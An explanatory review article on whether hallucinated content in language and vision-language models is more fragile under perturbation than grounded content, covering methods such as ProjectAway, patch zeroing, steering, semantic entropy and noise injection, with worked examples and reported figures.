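# Resistance to perturbation as a test of whether a model's content is grounded

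## Grounded and confabulated content, and two ways to disturb a model

Language models and vision-language models (which write text about pictures) sometimes produce specific statements that nothing in the picture, the prompt or their training supports. Researchers mostly call this hallucination. One proposed way to detect it is to disturb the model slightly and see which statements it still makes. The reasoning is that an invented statement changes more easily than a supported one because it has no evidence behind it.

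Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, give a case that shows both the appeal of the idea and the trouble with it. A vision-language model captioned a photo of four young men posing with frisbees around a picnic table. The caption also mentioned a car parked in the background, and there was no car. The researchers then edited the model's internal representation of the photo to weaken whatever in it matched "car", and had the model write the caption again. The car was gone, while the men, the table and the frisbees were still there. (The chairs of the first caption had dropped out too, and "several backpacks" had come in.)

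The researchers aimed the edit at the car and left the frisbees alone, so the frisbees' survival mostly shows that the edit was narrow. It is weak evidence that "car" was more fragile than "frisbee". A fairer comparison would apply the same edit, at the same strength, to the frisbees. One could also leave the model's internals alone and ask for ten more captions, or black out the photo. If an object is really in the photo, the model should keep mentioning it across the ten captions but stop when the photo is blacked out.

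Small models often invent objects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six open models caption 5,000 photographs. Between 15% (Gemma-4-E4B) and 26% (InstructBLIP-7B) of the object mentions they scored named something absent from the picture. Frontier models rarely misreport directly observable facts. In *HalluWorld* (2026), by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 0.4% of questions about such facts in small simulated grid worlds, but 25.3% of questions about cause and effect.

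### Grounded is not the same as true

Content is grounded when a model produces it because of relevant evidence. That evidence may be in the input, such as an image or a document, or the model may have learned it in training. Confabulated content is fluent and specific, but no such evidence supports it.

Neither definition depends on whether the content is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday and guesses "September 10". The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and if it is, the answer is both true and confabulated. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes the reverse case, in which a model copies a wrong date from a passage and gives an answer that is false but well grounded. A popular misconception that appeared often in the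 training data is also false but well grounded, because the model has plenty of evidence for it, even though that evidence is bad.

Whether content is grounded also depends on which source is meant. Huang imagines a passage that names the previous holder of an office, and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but out of date. A newer name may be correct and may have support in the training data, but it has none in the passage. A claim that content is grounded therefore needs to specify the source, and an experiment that removes the passage tests only for grounding in that passage.

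Published studies seldom label their data this way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that another common definition is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Liu and colleagues count any claim that is false relative to a fully specified reference world. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the hallucination papers from five conferences and found that only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. Most experiments end up comparing fragile answers with wrong answers, because checking an answer against an answer key is much easier than checking whether it had support.

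### Inside the model

The model in the picnic case has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a mapping network converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the picture and prompt together in a stack of layers. At each layer, the language model holds one vector, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word) and every image patch. The hidden state is written $h_l(x)$ for input $x$ at layer $l$. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each possible next token.

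The model then draws a token from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. The random seed determines the outcome of the draws, so two runs with the same prompt and different seeds can give different answers.

Researchers disturb the hidden states in several ways. Ablation removes a component, a direction or a connection to see what changes in the output. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding noise does the same with a random $v$. Enough noise will destroy any answer, true or false, so calling content fragile is meaningful only if the type and size of the perturbation are specified.

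A probe, by contrast, reads a model's hidden states without changing them. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those states, such as whether the answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention. Huang's recommended controls for interventions include a push of the same size in a random direction. If the random push removes "car" just as well, the effect depended little on the chosen direction.

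### Measuring spread, and scoring a detector

To measure how much an answer wanders, one can sample it several times, sort the samples into groups that share a meaning, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$. Take three samples of which two agree. Then $H = -\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.64$. Three samples that all agree give 0, and three that all differ give $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Kalai and colleagues ran into that maximum when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading the dates as day and month, the format they had requested). The right date is in autumn.

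*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calculates entropy over answers grouped by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answers are true, so two matching wrong dates and one right date also give 0.64.

A score like this becomes a detector when we treat high values as a warning. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly picked error above a randomly picked correct answer, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two errors have entropies of 1.10 and 0, and two correct answers have 0.64 and 0. Of the four pairs of an error and a correct answer, the detector ranks two correctly, one incorrectly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625. Real detectors can be about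 this weak. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), disagreement across ten samples from DeepSeek V4 Flash separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.616.

### Irrelevant perturbations and evidence perturbations

An irrelevant perturbation, such as a new random seed, a paraphrase of the question, or slight noise in the image, should make no difference to a grounded answer, so it is a good sign if the answer stays the same. An evidence perturbation changes the evidence itself, for example by removing or replacing the image. A grounded answer should then change too, so it is a bad sign if the answer stays the same.

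| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Irrelevant perturbation** | Good sign. Asked repeatedly which country has fado as its national music, a model answers "Portugal" every time. | Bad sign. Asked three times for one person's birthday, a model gives three dates. |
| **Evidence perturbation** | Bad sign. Someone alters a value printed in the picture, and the model still reports the old value. | Good sign. Someone adds a tiger face to a cluttered scene, and the model's count goes up by one. |

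LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the fado answers in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The two kinds of picture edit come from *VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark of image pairs in which a small edit changes the correct answer to the same question. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures cannot have used the part that changed.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, trained vision-language models on a sequence of tasks and measured their sensitivity to two kinds of change. They either masked evidence (text in the image, chart elements, document passages, regions of the picture) or made harmless changes such as mild noise, a paraphrase or a new chart style. After ordinary training, masking moved the model's output probabilities 2.6 times as far as the harmless changes did. A training method designed to preserve the model's use of evidence raised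 the ratio to 4.8. Compared with ordinary training, training with random masking made the model more sensitive to missing evidence but also to harmless changes, and the ratio fell to 2.2.

The drop in accuracy can be the same whether the visuals or only the wording changes, even when the effect on grounding differs. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that relied on what they were shown lost 18.2% on a grounding score when the visuals changed and 3.1% when only the wording did, but their accuracy fell by about 8% in both cases.

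Some content can be tested in only one of these ways. When a model answers from memory, the evidence lies in its training data, which a tester can't blank out for one question as they could a photo. The tester can still resample the answer, rephrase the question, disturb the hidden states, or put contrary claims in the prompt.

Another difficulty for the hypothesis is that some confabulated content may be stable. "Car" may have entered the picnic caption because captions of outdoor gatherings often mention cars. If so, the model could keep mentioning a car with a new seed, a paraphrase and perhaps even a different photo. Of the two confabulations, only the birthday guess has an obvious reason to be unstable, since hundreds of dates are about equally good guesses. Even that guess would be stable if the model answered "1 January" by default for unknown birthdays.

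### When fragility is part of the definition

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". They call an answer arbitrary if it is sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct target, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect, under identical instructions. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

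In this example, "KRAS G12" appears in both answers and only the last letter varies, so most of the answer is stable and one character is arbitrary. The letter is just as arbitrary when the model answers C as when it answers D. The 2024 definition does not count the C as a confabulation, because it is right, but a definition in terms of evidence does count it if no evidence in the model favours C.

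The larger difficulty is that this definition makes fragility part of the meaning of "confabulation". A blog post of the same title from OATML, the authors' research group at Oxford, describes a confabulating model as making something up for "no reason", and gives as a key test whether the answer changes with a new random seed. This combines a claim about grounding, that the model has no reason for its answer, with a claim about behaviour, that the answer changes. Once the behaviour defines the category, "confabulations change under resampling" is true by definition, and no experiment can confirm or refute it. Experiments can still measure how much ungrounded content is fragile, and how often grounded content is fragile as well.

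Farquhar and colleagues' own tests avoid this circularity because they scored their method against all wrong answers, including consistent ones. They therefore call their results a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations as they define them. That is fair, but the tests measured only how fragility relates to error, not how it relates to missing evidence.

Kim and colleagues instead use "confabulation" for errors that persist, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They call a wrong answer a confabulation if no paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting ever brings out the correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. If some variant does bring out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Under these definitions, the Sotorasib error is no longer a confabulation, while a persistent misconception becomes one. The three wrong birthdays count as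 confabulation in both papers, since they vary and are never right.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with about ten variants of each question. Of the wrong answers, 62% changed to the right one under at least one variant, 36% never did, and the remaining 2% involved an admission of uncertainty. The share of wrong answers that changed at all is at least 62%, because some of the others may have changed from one wrong claim to another. Using this result as evidence for a detector would require running the same variants on answers that were right the first time and counting how many of those change.

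Avoiding this circularity requires a label that does not depend on how the answer behaves when someone disturbs the model. Photographs with annotated objects come close to providing one. People have already marked what is in each picture, so the annotations show whether it contains a car before anyone alters the hidden states. Even this label is imperfect, since a model can name a real object from learned associations without using the part of the picture that shows it.

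## Erasing objects from a model's image representations

Jiang and colleagues also compared invented objects with real ones, a comparison missing from the picnic photo example. They took captions of 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of everyday object. They applied the same edit to each of these objects that a caption mentioned, whether or not it was in the photo. Invented objects disappeared from the new caption more than 80% of the time, while objects that were in the photo disappeared less than 20% of the time. This is the most direct test so far of whether invented content is easier to erase, though the gap has several possible explanations besides grounding.

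### Reading words from image patches

The edit builds on the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. This technique applies the model's output matrix $W_U$, normally used only after the last layer, to hidden states from earlier layers to see which words they already resemble. Jiang and colleagues applied it to image patches. For patch $k_i$ at layer $l$, this gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, including "car".

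Their "internal confidence" in an object $o$ is the highest probability that its word reaches on any patch at any layer:

$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h_l(k_i)\big)_o$$

In one example, LLaVA 1.5 captioned a photo of a man and a girl on a horse, and put a bench and a dining table in the background. Its internal confidence was 96% for the horse, 30% for the girl and 2% for the dining table. The researchers classed an object as invented if its internal confidence was below 10% for LLaVA or 20% for InstructBLIP. For detecting invented objects, internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 on InstructBLIP and 0.68 on LLaVA. The probability the model assigned to the object's word while writing the caption did about as well as guessing (0.55 and 0.47).

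The lens detects some objects much less reliably than others. For patches showing a toilet, the right word was among the top three predictions 92% of the time. For patches showing a person, it was 0.5%, perhaps because the lens decoded those patches as "skier", "doctor" or "girl". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports another problem: the lens often decodes patches in late layers as commas or as words like "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, the patches were decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". So low internal confidence can mean that the lens missed an object that the model did represent.

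### Subtracting a word from the picture

Jiang and colleagues call their edit ProjectAway. To erase a car, they pass the word "car" through the language model and keep the hidden state $t$ of its last token. They then compare $t$ with the hidden state $k$ of every image patch. Wherever the dot product $k \cdot t$ is positive, they replace $k$ with

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t$$

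and they leave the other patches alone. The fraction measures how much of $t$ the patch contains, and $\alpha$ sets how many times over to subtract it.

Suppose that $t = (2, 0)$ and $k = (3, 4)$. Then $k \cdot t = 6$ and $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 4$, so the patch contains 1.5 copies of $t$. With $\alpha = 1$ the edit subtracts exactly that much:

$$k' = (3, 4) - 1.5 \times (2, 0) = (0, 4)$$

The patch now has no component along "car", and its other component is unchanged. But the researchers used larger values of $\alpha$. Their setting for InstructBLIP, $\alpha = 1.5$, gives $(-1.5, 4)$, and their setting for LLaVA, $\alpha = 3.5$, gives $(-7.5, 4)$.

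In general, the edit multiplies the component along $t$ by $1 - \alpha$. In LLaVA, a patch that pointed towards "car" ends up pointing away from it two and a half times as strongly. The edit therefore does more than erase the car. It works more like adding evidence against a car to every patch that had any resemblance to one.

### What disappeared from the captions

The researchers erased one object at a time, had the model write the caption again, and checked whether the object was still in it. They identified invented objects with CHAIR, a standard scoring method that compares the object words in a caption with people's annotations of the photo. They also erased all of a caption's invented objects at once and, separately, all of its real ones.

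| Share of targeted objects that disappeared | InstructBLIP | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, erased one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real, erased one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Invented, erased together | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Real, erased together | 15.0% | 8.3% |

A single edit was about five times as likely to remove an invented object as a real one in InstructBLIP, and twelve times as likely in LLaVA.

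The edited captions also contained new invented objects. Erasing all the original invented objects at once removed nearly three quarters of them from the captions, but the total number of invented objects fell by only 41% on InstructBLIP (from 4,545 to 2,672) and 23% on LLaVA (from 4,372 to 3,348). If the removal rates apply to those totals, the edited captions introduced roughly 1,500 new invented objects on InstructBLIP and 2,200 on LLaVA. The number of real objects hardly changed, although a steady total can hide swaps, such as chairs for backpacks in the picnic caption.

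This turnover makes the removal rates harder to interpret. If a model invents different objects each time something makes it rewrite a caption, "car" may disappear because the caption is new. That would still be a kind of fragility, but it would have little to do with the edit targeting "car".

### Disappearance as a detector

Suppose someone erased each mentioned object in turn and flagged the ones that disappeared. The precision of this test would depend on the share of mentioned objects that were invented, which was 15.0% for InstructBLIP and 14.6% for LLaVA as measured by CHAIR. Out of 1,000 objects mentioned by InstructBLIP, 150 would be invented and 850 real. The test would flag 125 of the invented objects and 138 of the real ones, a precision of 48%. For LLaVA, it would flag 126 invented and 59 real objects, a precision of 68%. We calculated these precision figures ourselves. Jiang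 and colleagues used the edit to remove invented objects and did not propose it as a detector.

Those shares appear to count repeated mentions, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Counting each object once per caption makes more sense, because the edit targets an object rather than a single mention of it. Counted that way, 24.3% of InstructBLIP's objects and 22.5% of LLaVA's were invented, and the precision rises to 62% and 78%. That means 38% of InstructBLIP's flags and 22% of LLaVA's would still fall on real objects.

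The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of correct items it leaves unflagged. This average is 0.84 for InstructBLIP and 0.90 for LLaVA. On LLaVA, disturbing the patches was much more informative than reading them with the logit lens. A simpler test does as well. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, showed LLaVA 1.5 and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B the photo again and asked whether each object was in it. The probability of a "yes" separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

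### Why real objects survive the edit

Jiang and colleagues suggest that invented objects are easier to remove because they are more weakly present in the image representations. Weakness along $t$ can't be the whole explanation, because the edit scales with the strength of the match. If all of the model's information about an object lay along $t$, then $\alpha = 1$ would remove a strong component as completely as a weak one, and $\alpha = 3.5$ would push the strong component further below zero.

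Real objects must therefore survive because of information that $t$ doesn't capture. Patches that show a frisbee also carry its shape, its colour and the hand around it, and later layers may recover "frisbee" from these. An invented car may have little supporting it except a resemblance to the word. This explanation, in which real objects have more evidence behind them, would fit the fragility hypothesis well, but nobody seems to have tested it on these edits.

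It also means that real objects survive partly because the edit failed. If ProjectAway had removed all the evidence for the frisbee, a model that relied on the picture should have stopped mentioning it.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, removed much more of the evidence and got the opposite result. They gave models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. The picture supports the answer "eagle", but without it the model would say "parrot". On three LLaVA models, they took the 256 directions along which the hidden states varied most and removed them from the image patches. This reversed 34% to 42% of the answers that had followed the picture, but only 3% to 5% of those that had followed expectation. Removing random sets of 256 directions reversed almost no answers of either kind.

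In that experiment the grounded answers were the fragile ones. "Parrot" had never depended on the picture, so a model could lose most of the picture and still say it. The pattern was not universal, as it held on only five of eleven models with other designs. On Gemma-3, removing random directions reversed more of the picture-based answers than removing the chosen ones did. Still, it shows that an edit to image representations can single out grounded content as easily as invented content, depending on what it takes away. (Blanking out the whole picture is a blunter way to do the same thing.)

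### Tuning and missing controls

Jiang and colleagues tuned ProjectAway to remove invented objects from captions while keeping real ones. They tried many combinations of layers and strengths on 500 COCO photos whose captions contained at least one invented object, and ruled out any combination that reduced the number of real objects mentioned. This ruled out most layer combinations on InstructBLIP. At high strengths on LLaVA, the captions turned into nonsense and lost both real and invented objects.

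Choosing settings this way is sensible for a method meant to clean up captions, but it makes the removal rates weaker evidence about fragility in general. In the tuning runs, the researchers aimed the edit only at invented objects; real objects were present but not targeted. They do not report how quickly real objects disappear when the edit targets them at increasing strength. If invented objects disappeared more readily than real ones at every strength and in most layers, that would be evidence that they are more fragile, whereas a difference found only near the chosen settings would more likely come from the tuning.

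The paper also lacks the random-direction control that Huang recommends. Another useful control would be to erase "frisbee" and check whether "car" is still there. If the car disappeared in 60% of these control runs, most of the 86% removal rate on LLaVA would be due to invented objects being generally unstable. If it disappeared in 5%, the edit would be removing something specific to cars. The published figures are compatible with either result.

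### Size and position

Real objects may also survive erasure because they are larger or more central in the picture. Chen and colleagues found that a word's position in the caption alone detected invented objects with an AUROC of 0.89 on InstructBLIP and 0.83 on LLaVA 1.5 7B. Disappearance under ProjectAway gave similar values, though on different images. Models tend to invent objects late in a caption. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because models mention large, obvious objects first and small, hard-to-recognise ones later.

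The picnic caption fits this pattern. The car appeared in the last of the original caption's five sentences, and the edited caption had only four. A shorter caption will lose objects mentioned late, whether or not they are real. Shortening can't explain everything, because the total number of real objects held steady in the main experiment. But Jiang and colleagues do not compare invented objects with real ones mentioned equally late.

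An object's size can affect a model's answer even when the object is certainly in the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell cut out the object that contradicted the model's expectation, shrank it to half its size and pasted it back. This weakened the preference for the answer that the picture supported in all four models they tested. Pasting the object back at its original size made no difference.

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of this problem. LLaVA 1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches. For each object in a caption, they found the few patches the model attended to most when it wrote the object's name, replaced those patches with zeros, and had the model write the caption again. With eight patches zeroed, about 80% of the invented objects disappeared from the caption, compared with about 10% of the real ones. This is close to what Jiang and colleagues found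 for LLaVA, although the edit in *EAZY* doesn't use the object's word vector.

The real objects that disappeared tended to be small or at the edge of the picture. In one photo, the zeroed patches covered a ball completely. Size matters here because a bus covers many more than eight patches and a ball may not. ProjectAway instead edits every patch that matches the word, so even a large object has no matching patches left unedited. But a large object could still have more other traces than a small one, such as wheels and windows, from which the model can recover the word.

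Che and colleagues treated an object's disappearance as a sign that the model had invented it. On 200 photos that reliably led LLaVA 1.5 to invent objects, 79% of the objects they flagged were inventions. But 46% of all the objects in this set were invented, about twice the ordinary share. If 22.5% were invented, as in the captions that Jiang and colleagues collected from LLaVA, and the removal rates stayed the same, about 57% of the flagged objects would be inventions.

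They also tried filling the chosen patches with other content instead of zeros. An average patch, a random patch from the same picture and a neighbouring patch removed between 61% and 67% of the inventions, compared with 74% for zeros (with five patches). Most of the effect therefore came from losing the patches' original content. None of these variants tested whether the location mattered by zeroing an equal number of patches elsewhere in the picture.

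Many of the patches that led the model to report a nonexistent object showed something that looked like that object. The model reported a television from a microwave, a laptop from a black notebook, and a baseball glove from the ball. These are misreadings of evidence rather than claims made without any, but CHAIR counts both as hallucinations. If misreadings rest on weak evidence in a few patches, this edit may remove them easily, and the result may not carry over to objects that the model mentions purely from learned associations.

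### Editing without a target

ProjectAway needs a list of objects to erase. In a practical version, Jiang and colleagues used the model's internal confidence to choose the targets, which reduced the number of invented objects by 26% on InstructBLIP and 24% on LLaVA. Later methods drop the list and aim to weaken invented content in general. If they work without harming real content, that is indirect evidence that invented and real content differ inside the model.

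The simplest approach, also used with text-only models, is to steer the model with one fixed direction. VTI, for example, computes this direction by comparing a model's hidden states for normal and disturbed pictures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* that stronger VTI steering reduced the number of invented objects but also made captions steadily shorter, because it raised the chance at each step that the model would end the caption. Since invented objects come late in captions, ending early removes many of them without the model having to distinguish them from real ones.

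Steering can also damage other abilities. *Revis* (2026) reports that VTI lowered the share of captions containing something invented from 14% to 9%, but also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual reasoning, from 70 to 56. Steering with a direction that had the part related to language habits removed avoided this loss. *HaloProbe* (2026) notes that methods which amplify attention to the image or suppress language habits often make captions repetitive or unnatural.

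Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, tried to protect the visual evidence explicitly. At each step of writing, they split the hidden state into three perpendicular parts, $h = h_U + h_P + h_R$. The first part lies in a small set of directions taken from the image patches, with more weight on patches that resemble the current hidden state. The second comes from recent text, after removing anything it shares with the first, and the third is whatever remains. The edit keeps $h_U$ and shrinks the rest:

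$$h' = h_U + \frac{h_P}{1 + \lambda_n + \lambda_p} + \frac{h_R}{1 + \lambda_n}$$

For example, if $\lambda_n = \lambda_p = 1$, the text part shrinks to a third of its size and the remainder to half. The two strengths rise when the visual part is small or the text part is large.

The test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On the version that asks about common but absent objects, LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.5%. Its F1 score also rose, from 83.2 to 87.6. That score drops when a model misses objects that are present, so the edit did not simply make the model answer "no" more often.

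The mathematics guarantees that $h_U$ stays the same, but not that $h_U$ contains only genuine evidence. If the model has mistaken a microwave for a television and is about to write "television", the microwave patches may well get the most weight, and the edit would then preserve the mistake.

Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, borrowed a method that engineers use to remove noise from signals. They collected pairs of captions for the same pictures, one truthful and one with inventions, and compared the hidden states that the captions produced. For each direction $j$, let $\tau_j^2$ be the variance among the truthful captions and $\lambda_j$ the average squared difference within the pairs. The filter multiplies that direction by

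$$g_j = \left(\frac{\tau_j^2}{\tau_j^2 + \lambda_j}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a direction in which $\lambda_j$ equals $\tau_j^2$ keeps half its strength. This is gentler than Nullu, an earlier method that deletes the directions most associated with inventions, but the difference can be small in practice. Ali and colleagues used $\alpha = 60$ for LLaVA 1.5, at which a direction keeps only 0.3% of its strength even if $\lambda_j$ is a tenth of $\tau_j^2$.

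The share of captions with an invention fell from 17.4% to 14.9% on LLaVA, from 21.5% to 16.9% on MiniGPT-4, and from 19.6% to 15.4% on mPLUG-Owl2. With Nullu, the shares were 17.6%, 19.1% and 17.1%, respectively. The filtered captions overlapped slightly less with captions written by people (on LLaVA, a BLEU score of 0.151 instead of 0.159).

Ali and colleagues also ran a kind of control that Jiang and colleagues did not. In a separate test on MiniGPT-4, the filter reduced the share of captions with invented content from 23% to 13%. Shrinking all directions in the hidden states equally left the share at 24%, so the choice of directions clearly mattered. This result counts against the simplest version of the fragility idea, in which any large enough disturbance removes invented content first.

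Neither BLEU nor POPE shows how many real objects a method removes from captions. Wang and Lai counted them for their own method, which doesn't disturb the hidden states. It combines the model's answer to "Is there a car in this image?" with a probe, then has the model rewrite the caption without the most doubtful objects. On LLaVA 1.5, rejecting 20% of object mentions cut invented objects from 431 to 183 and lost 50 of 1,232 real ones. Rejecting 50% left only 19 invented objects but lost 412 real ones. Aiming ProjectAway at real objects at several strengths, and counting how many disappear at each, would show much more about fragility than the removal rate for real objects at one setting.

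### Newer models

Jiang and colleagues repeated part of their work on LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1, two models from 2024. When they used the model's internal confidence to choose which objects to erase, the share of captions that mentioned an invented object fell from 23.8% to 17.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% on Cambrian-1. The captions still covered the same share of the real objects. They did not report separate removal rates for real and invented objects on these models, so the original experiment's main comparison remains limited to InstructBLIP and LLaVA 1.5. Che and colleagues come closest to a replication. Their patch-zeroing detector had a precision of 77% on LLaVA-NeXT and 67% on Shikra, an older model.

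No one appears to have published a repeat of the ProjectAway comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues retested internal confidence and found it weaker on newer models. Its AUROC was 0.88 on InstructBLIP, but 0.69 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.70 on Gemma-4-E4B, where the position of the word did slightly better. This doesn't show that ProjectAway would fail on those models, because the edit and the internal confidence reading can perform differently, as they did on LLaVA 1.5.

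A repeat would also need better labels. Wang and Lai checked Qwen3-VL-8B's captions and found that CHAIR was wrong about 127 of the 440 objects it counted as invented. It had treated the colour orange as a fruit, "seated" as a seat, and "no dog" as a claim that there was a dog.

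## Adding noise inside the model

Unlike ProjectAway and the patch edits, random noise has no target. Researchers can add the same amount to every answer and see which answers change, which makes noise a fairer test of whether unsupported content is more fragile. (Replacing the whole picture or document with noise is an evidence perturbation instead.)

Studies of this kind differ in what they measured and in which patterns the researchers trained their detectors to show, which explains much of the apparent conflict between them. Some find or assume that wrong answers are less stable under a disturbance, while another holds that a disturbance moves the hidden states of truthful answers further.

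### Ten answers from ten slightly different models

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B-chat answer the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set ten times each. Before each answer, they drew a new vector of random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.07. They added this vector to the activations of the MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) in layers 20 to 32, and kept it the same for every token of the answer.

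The researchers set the temperature to zero so that only the noise could make the answers differ. They took the most common of the ten final numbers as the model's answer and used entropy to measure how much the ten varied. Entropy tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. This supports the fragility hypothesis fairly directly, since every question got the same kind of noise and nobody had trained a detector.

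The design's weakness is that the researchers judged right and wrong on the same noisy answers they used to measure entropy. A maths problem has one right answer but many wrong ones, so if the ten answers are all different, at most one can be right. High entropy and a wrong majority answer therefore tend to occur together anyway. It would be cleaner to mark the model's answer without noise first, then add noise and see whether the answer changes.

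### The Bayesian reading

Liu and colleagues justify the noise with an argument from Bayesian statistics. A finite set of training data $D$ doesn't determine a model's weights $\omega$ completely, and many settings would fit the data about equally well. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ should therefore be an average over all of these possible models:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

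Ordinary sampling uses a single $\omega$ and measures how widely that one model spreads its probability over different answers (aleatoric uncertainty). It doesn't measure how much models that fit the data equally well disagree with each other (epistemic uncertainty). Low epistemic uncertainty is close to what it means for an answer to be grounded in training data. The data probably determine a person's birthday if all the plausible models give the same date, but probably don't if each model gives a different one.

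Nobody can compute $p(\omega \mid D)$ for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a small region around the trained weights. Within this region, the biases of the MLP blocks (the constants they add) can vary by up to $\alpha$, and all other weights stay fixed. Adding a noise vector to the activations has roughly the same effect as changing these biases, so each draw of noise represents another plausible model.

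This noise is a rough substitute for the real distribution because it is equally wide in every direction. The real distribution would be wide in directions that the training data leave open and narrow in directions that they fix. No one checked whether the disturbed models still fit the training data, but they solved the problems as well as the original did, with 24.1% of majority answers right compared with 23.6% for ordinary sampling. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and dataset, using results on validation questions. That is a reasonable way to build a detector, but it means that $\alpha$ doesn't estimate how far the plausible models differ.

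### How much the noise helps

For detection, Liu and colleagues combined the noise with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5. On GSM8K, this raised the AUROC of answer entropy from 0.716 to 0.761. The two sources of variation overlap only partly. A question's entropy under noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with its entropy under sampling alone, so each accounts for about a third of the variance in the other. Without noise, the AUROC stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.0, but adding noise at 0.8 improved it further.

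The researchers repeated the comparison on five other models and two other datasets: CSQA, which has multiple-choice common-sense questions, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions the model must answer from memory.

| AUROC without noise → with noise | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 → 0.827 | 0.707 → 0.728 | 0.774 → 0.785 |
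| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.759 → 0.785 | 0.765 → 0.796 | 0.759 → 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The gains are largest on arithmetic and smallest on trivia. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the model reasons through GSM8K and CSQA problems in several steps, and the effect of the noise builds up along the way. This difference matters for the fragility hypothesis because an arithmetic slip is usually not a confabulation. The problem contains everything needed for the answer, but the model makes a mistake in working it out. An invented answer to a trivia question is much closer to the birthday guess, and on trivia the noise added at most 0.019. On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. With Llama-2-7B, an entropy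 based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.793 without noise, while semantic entropy reached only 0.772 with it.

The form of the noise made little difference. Noise centred on zero worked nearly as well as positive noise, and adding noise to a Llama 2 model helped whether it went into the lower, middle or upper layers. Reusing one vector in every layer worked better than drawing a new one for each layer (0.827 compared with 0.802 for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K), probably because separate vectors partly cancel out. When the researchers set the noise once per model, in proportion to the size of its activations, the gain for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K fell from 0.062 to 0.034. So noise helps without careful tuning, but tuning accounts for a good part of the gain.

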